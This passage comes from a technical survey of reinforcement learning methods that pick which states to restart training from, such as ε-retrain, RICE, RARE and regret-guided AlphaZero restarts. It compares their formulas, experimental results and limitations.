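They tested ε-retrain on two simulated running robots with speed limits (Hopper and HalfCheetah), a power network and a robot that navigates among obstacles, with 50 training runs per method. The running robots broke the speed limit much less often but earned lower returns, as expected, because the reward grows with speed. In navigation, ε-retrain reduced collisions and raised the return when combined with PPO, a widely used relative of TRPO. With TRPO, the final number of collisions was about the same, but the return was higher.

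A second set of experiments used "Lagrangian" versions of both algorithms, which raise the penalty for violations while the agent exceeds a fixed limit and lower it otherwise. The table gives the share of training steps on which agents violated their constraint.

| Task | PPO | PPO with ε-retrain | TRPO | TRPO with ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 57% | 4% | 51% | 25% |
| HalfCheetah | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
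| Power network | 44% | 59% | 58% | 79% |
| Navigation | 46% | 44% | 64% | 56% |

The increase on the power network is partly due to the method itself, since an agent that keeps restarting on an unstable grid will encounter more violations. Marzari and colleagues report that these agents still learned to manage the grid, while the ordinary Lagrangian agents did not solve the task efficiently. For the running robots, all versions respected the limits by the end of training. ε-retrain made training safer there, but its final agents earned less reward than the ordinary ones.

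For navigation, they also used *formal verification* to check how the trained networks behave across whole retrain areas. Simulation tests one state at a time, whereas a verifier passes intervals of inputs through the network layer by layer to calculate the range of actions that can come out. Where the answer is unclear, it splits the area into smaller pieces. Here it measured the share of each area in which the robot would choose a speed high enough to cause a collision. The result covers a single decision, so it doesn't give the chance of a collision over a whole journey or show how often the robot gets into such a situation.

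Marzari and colleagues used the verifier to compare four algorithms, with and without ε-retrain, on three retrain areas. The unsafe share was smaller with ε-retrain in ten of the twelve comparisons. In the third area, for example, it fell from 0.59% to 0.22% for PPO but rose from 0.8% to 1% for TRPO. No unsafe share exceeded 1%, and the three areas came from ε-retrain's own training runs, so this too is evidence about known weak regions. In trials with a physical robot, the ε-retrain agent took longer, safer routes in several awkward situations where the ordinary TRPO agent collided. The researchers present these trials as demonstrations and give no success rates.

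A cost signal detects only failures that break the rule, so it misses a robot that circles forever without touching anything. Restarting one step before a violation may also be too late. In a one-cell-wide Racetrack corridor, a car moving three cells per step with a wall two cells ahead will crash whatever it does. Practice is useful only from earlier states, where the car can still brake in time.

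### Restarting where the choice of action matters most

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method designed for agents whose training has stalled, looks for the moment that decides an episode. It uses an explanation method, a technique for working out which of an agent's decisions mattered to the result.

The explanation comes from a second network, the *mask*. In each state, the mask either lets the agent's action through or replaces it with a random one. Cheng and colleagues train it with the reward

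R′ = R + αm,

where R is the agent's ordinary reward, m is 1 if the mask substitutes a random action and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a small bonus. The mask therefore learns to substitute random actions wherever they do little harm. A state is *critical* if the mask is likely to let the agent's own action through. To choose a restart, RICE runs the agent for one episode and takes the most critical state along the way.

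Critical states often differ from the states where the agent performs worst. A car that approaches a sharp bend at speed and always brakes in time is in a critical state, because a random action would probably make it crash, yet its success rate is perfect. In a dead end where the agent crashes every time, random actions don't make the outcome worse, so the mask marks the agent's choices as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, that the agent may already have learned the best action in a critical state, in which case restarting there brings little benefit. They suggest filtering the states by prediction error or by whether the policy is still changing.

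RICE mixes these restarts with ordinary starts and adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues support the design with a bound on how far the retrained agent falls short of the best policy from ordinary starts:

shortfall ≤ constant · e / (1 − γ)² · max over s of d*(s) / d̂(s).

Here e limits how much the retrained agent could still gain by choosing better actions, on average over the states it visits. The ratio compares how often the best policy visits a state, d*(s), with how often critical-state sampling selects it, d̂(s). The bound is lower when the sampling covers the best policy's states more fully.

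The argument depends on some strong assumptions. The first is that a random action is, on average, no better than the agent's own in every state. This is most likely to fail in the worst states. If the agent always drives into the wall of a dead end, for example, a random action may well be better. The original agent must also already visit every state that the best policy visits, and Cheng and colleagues say that RICE does not work well when this coverage is very poor. Finally, they assume that a policy with a higher return always covers the best policy's states at least as well as one with a lower return, but they check this only in an example with two states. Even if all these assumptions hold, the result only lowers an upper bound on the shortfall, so the shortfall itself may not shrink.

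The experiments are more persuasive, because they include a control that changes only the choice of restart state. Critical states gave better results than randomly chosen states that the agent had visited in all eight dense-reward tasks, although the difference was tiny for the simulated Hopper robot (3,664 against 3,649). In a driving task, retraining raised the score from 10.3 to 17.0 with critical states, but only to 11.7 with random ones. An older method that restarted only from critical states, without ordinary starts or the exploration reward, lowered the driving score to 7.6. RICE also performed badly when every episode began in a critical state, and it usually performed best when at most half of them did. These results show that the choice of restart state matters, but the experiments did not include a comparison between critical states and low-performance ones.

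### Saving the game before Pac-Man dies

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to play Pac-Man from a text version of the maze. The model had to eat every ordinary pellet without losing all its lives to the ghosts. Training had seven stages of increasing difficulty. Only the last, with four ghosts and 118 pellets, used restarts, because small changes in the restart position could make the rest of the game much easier and so alter the difficulty of the earlier stages.

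During this stage the simulator saved complete game states at several points between 4 and 32 steps before each death, including deaths in games the model later won with its remaining lives. Using several points makes it more likely that some restarts come before the decisive mistake. The developers aimed to start 80% of episodes from these states and used an ordinary start when no suitable state was available.

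On eight mazes held out from training, the model went from winning none of 96 games at this difficulty to winning 78, with every game begun from an ordinary start. But it was already winning 57 just before the last stage, the first to use restarts. In that stage the model also practised mainly at the new difficulty, and no ablation (a comparison run with one component removed) shows how much each change contributed to the other 21 wins. Wang and colleagues list matched comparisons of this kind as future work.

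They did examine what the model practised in the restarts. In one batch, it won all 192 training games, 132 of which were restarts at the final difficulty. Of those restarts, 96 began with 15 or fewer pellets left, including 48 with only one. All 132 restarts came from only eleven saved states, taken from three games on two mazes. In the next batch, the model won 114 of 120 restarted games but only 16 of 36 from ordinary starts at the same difficulty.

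Those two batches are extreme. Over 50 earlier updates, the model won 65% of restarted games and 63% of games from ordinary starts, so restarts were not always easier. During those updates, the 64 saved states still came from at most five mazes at a time. A state shortly before a death may also be easy, because Pac-Man may have died there through a single bad move that the model rarely makes.

### Showing the agent what to do near a failed test

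An agent restarted in a difficult state has to find its way out by trial and error. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) also give the agent examples of success. They change the experience the agent replays but not the states it starts from.

In the main experiments, the agent plays levels of the video game Super Mario Bros. A search program first finds one way through the level, backing up whenever Mario dies. The places where it had to back up become the safety tests, because a wrong move there kills Mario but there is a way past. A genetic algorithm then varies the successful sequence of actions to produce many other successful runs.

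To test an agent, Tappler and colleagues repeat the recorded actions until they reach one of these dangerous places, then let the agent take over for a limited number of steps, with a 1% chance of a random action at each step. If the agent dies, they add the parts of the successful runs that pass nearby to a second replay buffer. During repair, the share of training examples from this buffer rises gradually from zero to one half to avoid an abrupt change in the training data. The training objective also raises the estimated value of the demonstrated actions relative to the alternatives.

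On the third level, the first round of repair reduced test failures almost to zero, but the average reward was low because the agents now died at a place that no test covered. Tappler and colleagues added demonstrations from near that place, and a second round raised the reward while keeping test failures low. On the fourth level, the first round fixed most of the original failures but caused so many new ones elsewhere that overall safety got worse. After the second round, only one test still failed, and it did so in three of the five runs.

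Further ordinary training for the same number of episodes did not make the agents safer on either level. But ordinary training used no demonstrations, so the comparison cannot show whether the benefit came from choosing demonstrations near the failures or from having any demonstrations of success. A fairer control would replay the same number of demonstrations from random parts of the level.

### What each method detects and requires

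| Method | What marks a state for retraining | What it can miss | What the simulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing-guided training | A lower return than from a harder version of the state | Equal failure from both versions, and occasional failures | Start from both states of each pair |
| ε-retrain | A rule violation on the next step | Failures that break no rule, and earlier mistakes | Report violations and start from a given range of observations |
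| RICE | A large loss if a random action replaces the agent's | States where the agent does no better than chance | Return to a visited state |
| Pac-Man restarts | A death within the next 4 to 32 steps | Games that run out of time | Save and restore the complete game |
| Repair with demonstrations | A failed safety test | Weak states that the tests do not cover | Reach the same place by repeating recorded actions |

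Restoring a saved game is the simplest of these requirements. For ε-retrain, the simulator may have to find a robot position that would produce a given set of sensor readings. Testing-guided training requires someone who knows what makes a state easier, and it can also take a lot of testing. With ten runs per state, each test of a pool of 1,000 pairs of states takes 20,000 episodes, and the 50 tests in a training run take a million.

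Recording failures during training avoids that extra work and can produce almost the same weights as scoring every region. Suppose region J supplies a share β(J) of the ordinary starts and the agent succeeds from it with probability E(J). If the developer saves one state from the region for each failure and later picks restarts uniformly from everything saved, region J's share of the restarts is proportional to β(J)(1 − E(J)), which is the EID formula without its floor.

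However, the estimates behind these weights are much rougher. On a Racetrack map with 606 starting cells, 10,000 ordinary episodes include only about 17 from each cell, whereas an evaluation stage runs 738 from each. Once restarts begin, a region with more restarts can also produce more saved failures, which lead to still more restarts there. Merging similar failures, as ε-retrain does, limits this build-up.

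## The case for weighting by possible improvement instead of low score

Neither a low score nor a count of failures measures how much the agent could improve. An agent that had mastered Racetrack's narrow alley, for example, would still score low there, so the alley would keep getting extra episodes. The same caution applies to failure-driven restarts, which *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) compares with uniform restarts in a card game.

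An alternative is to weight states by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable performance from a state and the agent's current performance there. Suppose the agent succeeds from state A with probability 0.30, while the best possible policy would succeed with probability 0.35. From state B, the agent succeeds with probability 0.60 and the best possible policy with probability 0.95. Weighting by failure rate gives A a weight of 0.70 and B a weight of 0.40, so A gets 64% of the extra episodes. Weighting by regret gives A 0.05 and B 0.35, so B gets about 88%.

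If training can close both gaps, training on state B would improve the agent more than training on state A. If a tenth of ordinary episodes start in each state, perfect play from A would raise the overall success rate by half a percentage point, and perfect play from B would raise it by three and a half. But a large gap doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn quickly from a state, and the developer rarely knows the best achievable value.

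### Learnability, and states where the agent never succeeds

An agent that never reaches the goal from some state may have a great deal to gain there but no success to learn from. *Learnability* is a score that takes this into account. Let X be 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the probability of success. Because X² always equals X, the variance of the outcome is

Var(X) = E[X²] − (E[X])² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

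The score p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and is zero when it always fails or always succeeds. Rutherford and colleagues also interpret the score as expected improvement, because p is the chance of a success the agent can learn from and 1 − p is how much it can still improve.

An agent may learn nothing from a state where it never succeeds, and this is clearest with policy-gradient methods. These methods make an action more likely if it led to a better result than usual. Some of them run a group of attempts from the same start and subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a group contributes nothing to the update.

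In a group of g independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance that all succeed or all fail is pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ. With eight attempts, this is about 92% when p is 0.01 and under 1% when p is 0.5. In the language-model experiments of *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training.

Foster and colleagues also show that the improvement from one small update is at most proportional to p(1 − p). Low learnability is therefore a good reason to skip a state, but the agent may still learn little from a state with high learnability.

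A lack of successes matters less if the reward distinguishes between failures. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows that a policy can stop improving when success is rare, and that rewarding an acceptable fallback answer can help it start improving again. In Racetrack, discounting reduces the penalty for a later crash. Deep Q-learning can also pass value back from neighbouring states that the agent already handles, so a Racetrack cell with no successes may still be worth practising from.

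Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, bring the best achievable success probability, p*, into the score. They analyse a simple learner in one-step tasks, where one action reaches the goal with some fixed probability and the other never does. Its expected progress on a task is

2ηp(1 − p/p*),

where η is the learning rate. If p* is 1, this is proportional to p(1 − p). For the general case they propose the score p(p* − p), the chance of success multiplied by the regret. It ranks tasks exactly as their formula does only if p* is the same for all of them, because the two differ by a factor of p*.

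The table adds two states, C and D, to A and B. The agent never succeeds from C, though a better policy usually would. D is the middle of the narrow alley after the agent has learned to drive it perfectly.

| State | Current success, p | Best achievable, p* | Failure rate, 1 − p | Regret, p* − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) | Combined score, p(p* − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
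| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.210 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| D | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.000 |

Learnability gives D almost the maximum score even though the agent has nothing left to learn there. An outcome can vary because the agent has half learned a skill or because the environment is random, and p(1 − p) cannot distinguish between the two. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, which excludes Racetrack because its ground is slippery.

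Tzannetos and colleagues also tested training that concentrates on the states with the lowest success rates. In one task the agent steers a point through a gate, and in the other, BasicKarel, it rearranges a grid with simple commands. After a million training steps, agents that practised mainly on the hardest starts scored 0.01 on both tasks. Uniform sampling from the same pool of starts gave 0.36 and 0.64. Their own method, which used p(1 − p) with the value network's estimate of p, scored 0.71 on both tasks. Its gain over uniform sampling on BasicKarel is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

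These agents learned from scratch, so at first they failed almost everywhere. The hard-start rule was also far more extreme than EID, because it weighted each start by exp(β(1 − p)). If β is 10, a start with no successes gets about 148 times as many episodes as one with a 50% success rate. Under EID, with its floor of 0.2, the ratio is 1.7. The result is evidence against concentrating practice on states where the agent has almost no chance of success, but it is weak evidence about moderate extra practice for a mostly competent agent.

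Rutherford and colleagues tested the role of the best achievable score more directly. In simulated robot navigation, weighting levels by 1 − p worked about as well as weighting them by learnability after they removed the unsolvable levels. On solvable levels the best possible success rate is 1, so 1 − p is the regret. Without that filter, weighting by 1 − p performed badly because it favoured unsolvable levels.

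### How RARE chooses where to restart

RARE extends evaluation stages to tasks where every episode begins from the same few states. In the version of Racetrack that Gros and colleagues use for it, the car begins at a starting line instead of anywhere on the map, so reweighting the ordinary starts would achieve little. RARE repeats this cycle:

1. Choose either an ordinary start or a state from the *archive*, a store of states that the agent visited earlier.
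2. Restore that state in the simulator. If the simulator can't do this, use a second policy to steer the agent there.
3. Run the episode and train the network.
4. Add visited states to the archive if the network's value estimate has a large error there or if the state is unfamiliar. To measure familiarity, RARE trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights. The imitation is poor for states that the agent has rarely seen.
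5. After 10,000 episodes, cut the archive to a fixed size, such as 151 states on the Maze map. RARE either keeps one state from each cluster of similar states or chooses states that lie far apart.
6. Use deep statistical model checking to score the agent from every archived state and every ordinary start, then estimate the regret and set new weights.

The estimate of regret is

R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E(s),

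where E(s) is the agent's current score from state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. E_best(s) is the best score that any nearby state received in an earlier evaluation stage. If RARE has never evaluated a nearby state, it sets E_best(s) to 1, which gives newly found states extra practice.

To balance original and archived starts, RARE calculates ψ, the agent's average score from the ordinary starts, and keeps it between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of starting in state s is then proportional to

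(1 − ψ)(R̂(s) + ε) for an ordinary start, and
ψ(R̂(s) + ε) for an archived state,

with a floor ε of 0.2. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities. Gros and colleagues print a different denominator, based on 1 − R̂(s) + ε, which does not make the probabilities add up to 1.

When the agent does badly from the ordinary starts, ψ is small and each of those starts gets more weight. As the agent improves, weight moves to the archived states. This is meant to keep the agent from forgetting the original task. But ψ applies to individual states, so each group's share of episodes also depends on how many states it contains. Suppose there are two ordinary starts and 150 archived states, all with the same estimated regret. Even when ψ is 0.2, the ordinary starts get only 5% of the episodes. A developer who wants them to get 80% has to normalise the two groups separately.

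This version of the method is called RAREID. A second version, RAREPR, chooses between the ordinary starts and the archive with equal probability. It uses regret in the replay buffer instead, replaying a transition more often if the episode it came from began in a state with high estimated regret.

### Results with and without the regret estimate

Gros and colleagues compared RARE with Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states, and with deep Q-learning, with and without prioritised replay. On the Racetrack map River, RARE did about as well as the others. On Maze and a larger map called Hansen-bigger, both versions of RARE achieved higher returns and reached the goal more often than the others. In one Racetrack example, the probability of reaching the goal was 0.50 with deep Q-learning, 0.65 with Go-Explore and 0.74 with RARE.

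The MiniGrid task required the agent to open a door and avoid moving obstacles. Neither version of deep Q-learning found the goal. Go-Explore did, and both versions of RARE performed clearly better than Go-Explore.

The averages cover only the agents that solved the task, meaning they reached the goal at least once. If two out of five agents reach it 80% of the time and the other three never do, the average is 0.80 instead of 0.32. A method whose five agents all score 0.70 would look worse, though most developers would prefer it. The averages therefore measure how well successful agents perform, but not how reliably each method produces them.

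RARE differs from deep Q-learning in both its restarts and its use of regret, so Gros and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the two effects. They designed another map, Maze-extended, where narrow passages limit the best possible success rate from the bottom cells. They then replaced R̂(s) with 1 − E(s), so that RARE kept its restarts but weighted states by low score.

Go-Explore covered most of this map evenly but found no way through the tight alley at the bottom. The low-score version of RAREPR solved the alley but spent too much training there, and the version with the regret estimate trained there less. For RAREID, Gros and colleagues also compared final performance, and the regret estimate clearly raised both the average return and the probability of reaching the goal. This is the most direct evidence here for weighting by regret instead of low score, but it comes from one map built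 to show the difference.

RARE's benefits vary more in other tasks. *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025) added RARE to two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, for simulated robots with continuous movements. In a circling task with five training runs per method, RARE usually matched or improved on the original algorithm, with one clear exception.

In a second task, where the robot moves to a goal past obstacles, Scherer ran each method only once, and the results were mixed. In one difficult setting with sparse rewards, PPO's average return rose from 1.30 to 5.58 with RARE, but the chance of surviving an episode fell from 0.85 to 0.36. Scherer suspects that the ordinary agent survived because it did very little. RARE used return to estimate regret in these experiments, so it did not directly optimize for survival.

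### Regret-Guided Search Control

AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, normally starts each game from the starting position. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search looks ahead before every move. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGSC, a method that restarts some games from positions the program misjudged. An earlier method, Go-Exploit, also restarts from past positions but chooses them uniformly at random.

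After a game with result z, the "regret" of the position at move t is

R(sₜ) = 1/(T − t) · Σᵢ (V(sᵢ) − z)², summed from i = t to the end of the game at T.

V(sᵢ) is the search's estimate for the move it chose. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, each position estimated at 0.8 adds a squared error of 3.24 when the program goes on to lose, but only 0.04 when it wins.

This formula measures evaluation error, not distance from optimal play. Suppose a position is winning, but the program misses the only winning move, predicts a loss and loses. Its estimate of −1 matches the result, so R is 0, though its true regret is as large as possible. Self-play may eventually find the winning move, but until then R gives RGSC no reason to restart from that position. Conversely, if the program wins half its games from a position and correctly estimates its value as 0, the squared error is 1 whoever wins.

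Prioritised replay has the same two weaknesses. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, address the problem of noise by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − true average)² + variance of the outcome.

Learning can reduce one part of an agent's prediction error, but the rest is noise. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues estimate both parts with a group of networks and prioritise transitions where the reducible part is large relative to the noise. On a suite of 57 Atari games, agents trained this way outperformed comparable agents that used ordinary prioritised replay. But the method doesn't help with a failure that the network correctly predicts, because the reducible error there is zero.

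RGSC needs a network to find promising restarts because many positions in the search tree never occur in a game and so have no result. Predicting R directly is difficult, since most positions have almost no error and the error changes as the program learns. Tsai and colleagues therefore train a *ranking network* that only has to put the most misjudged positions first. It gives each position a score γ, which a softmax turns into a probability:

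ρ(s) = exp(γₛ) / Σ exp(γₛ′), summed over all candidate positions s′.

Training minimises −log Σ ρ(s) exp(R(s)), which falls as the network moves probability towards positions with a large R. In all three games tested, RGSC played better with this network than with one trained to predict R. A separate network still estimates R for positions that the program never played.

The highest-ranked positions go into a *prioritised buffer*, which holds 100 positions in the main experiments. Once the buffer is full, a new position gets in only if its R is higher than the lowest R in it. Half the games begin from the normal starting position and half from a position in the buffer. The probability of choosing a buffered position is proportional to R¹⁰, so a position whose R is 20% higher than another's comes up about six times as often. After each game from a buffered position, RGSC averages the old R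 with the new one, so the position gradually loses priority as the program evaluates it better.

Tsai and colleagues trained programs for 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, using the same number of training positions for each method. The table shows RGSC's lead in Elo points, which measure playing strength.

| Game | Lead over AlphaZero | Lead over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 |
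| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 |
| Average | 77 | 89 |

A lead of 77 points corresponds to scoring about 61% in direct play. These figures are averages of only two training runs per game, but RGSC also had the highest win rate against established programs in all three games.

Another experiment comes closer to retraining an agent that is already good. Tsai and colleagues started with a well-trained 9×9 Go program that won 69.3% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source program, with a network of similar size. After 40 more training iterations with RGSC, it won 78.2%. Ordinary AlphaZero training gave 70.2% and Go-Exploit 69.2%. Go-Exploit didn't improve the program, which suggests that restarting uniformly from stored positions does little for a strong program because it already handles most of them well.

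The average R of positions in the buffer fell between entry and removal. In Go, it fell from 0.655 to 0.296. Part of this drop may be a selection effect. A position enters the buffer after an unusually large error, so the error in the next game from it would probably be smaller even without any learning.

One Go example is better evidence that the program learned something. It starts from a position that White can win only by creating a standoff in which neither player can safely capture the other's stones. Within a few training iterations, the win rate from this position rose from 47% to over 90%. The win rate from a different position with the same pattern rose from 47% to 85%.

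*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that plays several continuations from positions where the evaluation is uncertain. The paper reports 58.5% better sample efficiency in early training on 9×9 Go and 47.3% better in late training on 19×19 Go.

Both methods support the idea of choosing positions by what the program has yet to learn. But RGSC's experiments compare misjudged positions only with uniformly chosen ones and ordinary starts, so they don't show whether evaluation error is a better guide than low scores. They also don't test the kind of regret in the example with states A and B. Tsai and colleagues come closest to testing it in a toy problem with a tree of choices, where they measured the gap between the highest estimated value and the current one. Restarts weighted by this gap earned more reward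 than uniform restarts.

### When the best achievable value is wrong

The case for regret weighting depends on accurate estimates of the best achievable value. In the example with states A and B, the true regrets differ by 0.30. The method still ranks the states correctly if both estimates of the best value are off by less than 0.15. If the estimate for A is more than 0.15 too high and the estimate for B is more than 0.15 too low, the method favours the wrong state.

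The table applies RARE's floor of 0.2 to these two states, with both in the archive. The shares assume that the regret estimates are not rescaled further.

| How the developer estimates the best value | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimated regret, A and B | A's share of starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.05 and 0.35 | 31% |
| As 1 everywhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 and 0.40 | 60% |
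| From an easier neighbour of A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 and 0.35 | 59% |
| As the agent's best score so far | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 50% |

If the best value is 1 in every state, weighting by regret is identical to weighting by low score. RARE initially estimates a best value of 1 for any state that has no evaluated neighbour, and only later evaluations can lower that estimate.

Those later evaluations can make the estimate too high or too low. Two Racetrack states can be numerically close but differ greatly in difficulty, for example if a car can brake in time from one but not the other. RARE may then use the easier state's score as the target for the harder one, which makes the estimate too high. Conversely, if the agent has never done better than 0.60 from B or any nearby state, E_best is 0.60 and the estimated regret is zero. B then gets only the floor weight, even though the agent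 could improve by 0.35. RARE's estimate is good at finding states where the agent used to do better or does better nearby, but it can miss a weakness that affects a whole region.

This also makes the ablation on Maze-extended harder to interpret. RAREPR spent less time in the difficult alley once it used the regret estimate, which could mean that the agent had reached the best achievable score there or only that its score had stopped rising. Overall performance was higher, so the shift helped on this map. On a map where the agent was stuck in a region where it could still improve, the same estimate could reduce practice there too early.

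Random errors do less harm than consistent ones. Tzannetos and colleagues found that their method still worked well when they added noise of up to 0.2 to its value estimates. But taking the best of several noisy scores biases the estimate upwards. If an agent's true success rate is 35% and each evaluation stage runs 738 episodes, the best of ten measurements will average about 0.38. The extra 0.03 is small compared with B's true regret of 0.35, but it is more than half of A's.

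Tzannetos and colleagues also set p* to 1 in their experiments because they expected an ideal policy to succeed everywhere. They warn that this could work badly if the true values of p* are all below 0.5. If p* is 0.4, for instance, the combined score should be highest at a success rate of 0.2 and fall to zero at 0.4. With p* set to 1, the score keeps rising all the way to 0.4, so the agent practices most on the states where it has no room left to improve.

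Biased estimates of regret have caused similar trouble for methods that use regret to choose whole levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that biased estimates misdirected training in a game with keys and chests, and that an estimator that used the exact value of the best return did better.

Even when the best achievable value is correct, its gap from the agent's score can overstate the possible improvement if the agent can't tell two states apart. Suppose a robot reaches two junctions that look identical to it, and the exit is on the left at one and on the right at the other. The best achievable success rate from each junction is 1, but a robot that doesn't remember its route can average at most 0.5 across the two. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls the remaining gap irreducible regret and shows that it can stall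 training, because a method that prioritizes high regret keeps returning to cases where the agent can't improve and neglects others where it could.

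## The case for uniform training and broad coverage

Low scores, failure records and regret estimates can all direct training to the wrong states. Training evenly across states avoids this risk because it doesn't rely on any of them. Broad coverage also matters because an agent learns little about states it almost never reaches in training.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives two examples of how training only from the ordinary start states can fail. In the first, the agent has to get from the left end of a row of 50 states to the right end, but two of its three actions move it left. An agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and before then it has no reward to learn from. The second has two states, i and j, and the agent initially spends 80% of its time in i. What it learns in i makes it stay there longer,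 so it visits j less and learns more slowly in j. Its share of time in j drops as low as one part in ten million, and its average reward stops rising for a very long time.

### The distribution-mismatch bound

Their remedy is to begin training from a restart distribution μ that covers the states more evenly. In each round, their algorithm looks for a policy that chooses better actions on average over the states visited in training, and mixes a little of it into the current policy. It stops when the largest average advantage still available is small. If that advantage is below ε, the agent's shortfall from the best policy, measured from the ordinary starts, is at most

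ε / (1 − γ) · max over s of d*(s) / d(s).

Here d*(s) is the share of time the best policy spends in state s after an ordinary start, and d(s) is the share the current policy spends there in training. Both shares give less weight to later steps, and the values are scaled to lie between zero and the largest possible reward. The ratio measures the mismatch between the states a good policy visits and those training covers. RICE's bound on restarts from critical states has a similar form.

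Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the best policy spends half its time in each. For the table, suppose also that ε is 0.0001, γ is 0.9 and the largest reward is 1.

| Training time in A | Training time in B | Largest ratio | Limit on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 10% | 5 | 0.005 |
| 99% | 1% | 50 | 0.050 |
| 10% | 90% | 5 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 0% | Infinite | None |

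When B gets 1% of the training, an average advantage of 0.0001 can hide an advantage of 0.01 at B, and the best policy would benefit from that advantage half the time. The fourth row shows the risk of targeting. If a developer gives B 90% of the training because the agent does badly there, the smaller share left for A weakens the guarantee.

Kakade and Langford also give a looser version that depends directly on the restart distribution:

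shortfall ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² · max over s of d*(s) / μ(s).

With N states and uniform restarts, μ(s) is 1/N, so the ratio cannot exceed N. Any other distribution gives some state a probability below 1/N, and the ratio would exceed N if the best policy spent all its time in that state. Uniform restarts are therefore the safest choice for a developer who knows nothing about which states good policies visit. If the developer does know, starting episodes in those states can work better, as Kakade and Langford suggest.

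The bound is a stronger argument against abandoning states than against moderate targeting. With equal base probabilities, EID's floor of 0.2 gives every region at least a sixth of its uniform share of starts, so the ratio is at most six times its value with uniform starts. Without the floor, this version of the bound gives no guarantee if the best policy visits a region with a perfect score.

### What a limited budget changes

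Comparing restart distributions by this bound assumes the same ε for each, but a developer with a fixed number of episodes may reach a smaller ε with one distribution than with another. Suppose uniform restarts reach an ε of 0.01 with a mismatch ratio of 20, while targeted restarts reach 0.001 with a ratio of 100. The products are 0.2 and 0.1, so the targeted restarts have the better guarantee despite their larger ratio.

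Kakade and Langford prove that their algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² rounds, where R is the largest reward. For R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 720,000 rounds. This limit is the same for every restart distribution, but each round includes a learning problem, and they don't establish how much data that problem needs. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether 10,000 episodes would help more if spread over a whole map or concentrated in its dead ends.

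An update that improves performance under μ may not improve performance from the ordinary starting states. Kakade and Langford suggest mixing some ordinary starting states into μ, which makes it possible to improve both at once but doesn't ensure it.

### Uniform starts, stored states and replay

"Uniform" can refer to starting states, stored states or replayed transitions, and none of these choices gives every state equal training time.

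| What the developer samples uniformly | Example | What remains uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible starts | Racetrack, with the car at rest on any free cell | Many routes may pass through the same few cells |
| Stored states the agent has visited | Restarts from an archive of game positions | Frequently visited states may have many copies |
| Transitions in the replay buffer | Ordinary deep Q-learning | Replay reproduces the agent's own pattern of visits |

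If an archive contains 900 copies of one opening position and one copy each of 100 later positions, a uniform draw will select the opening 90% of the time. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in replay. The agent starts at the left end of a 50-state chain and moves at random, so it seldom gets near the goal at the other end, and uniform replay mostly updates states near the start.

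Uniform replay therefore can't provide the coverage that the mismatch bound requires. Its good results against prioritised replay support only the narrower claim that a developer may gain little by reweighting experience the agent already has.

### Prioritised replay loses its advantage

Panahi and colleagues designed the chain to favour prioritised replay. The only reward comes at the far end, so an agent should learn faster by replaying the rewarded step first and then the steps leading up to it. They compared uniform replay with three prioritised methods: the full method of Schaul and colleagues, a plain version without its corrections, and a version that reduces noise by estimating the average prediction error in each state.

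When the agent only estimated the values of a fixed policy, using a separate table entry for each state, all three prioritised methods learned faster than uniform replay. When a neural network replaced the table, their advantage shrank, and the error of plain prioritised replay rose sharply early in training. Panahi and colleagues think that it replayed the rewarding step too often, so the network also overestimated the values of nearby states. The agent then used those overestimates as learning targets for other states.

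The advantage disappeared when the agent also had to improve its policy. Even when the agent stored its values in a table, none of the three methods beat uniform replay in the main comparison, although the plain version improved when no transition was repeated within a batch. With neural networks, the results overlapped too much to separate the methods, even after 50 runs. In four other small control tasks, with 100 runs per method, no form of prioritisation learned faster than uniform replay.

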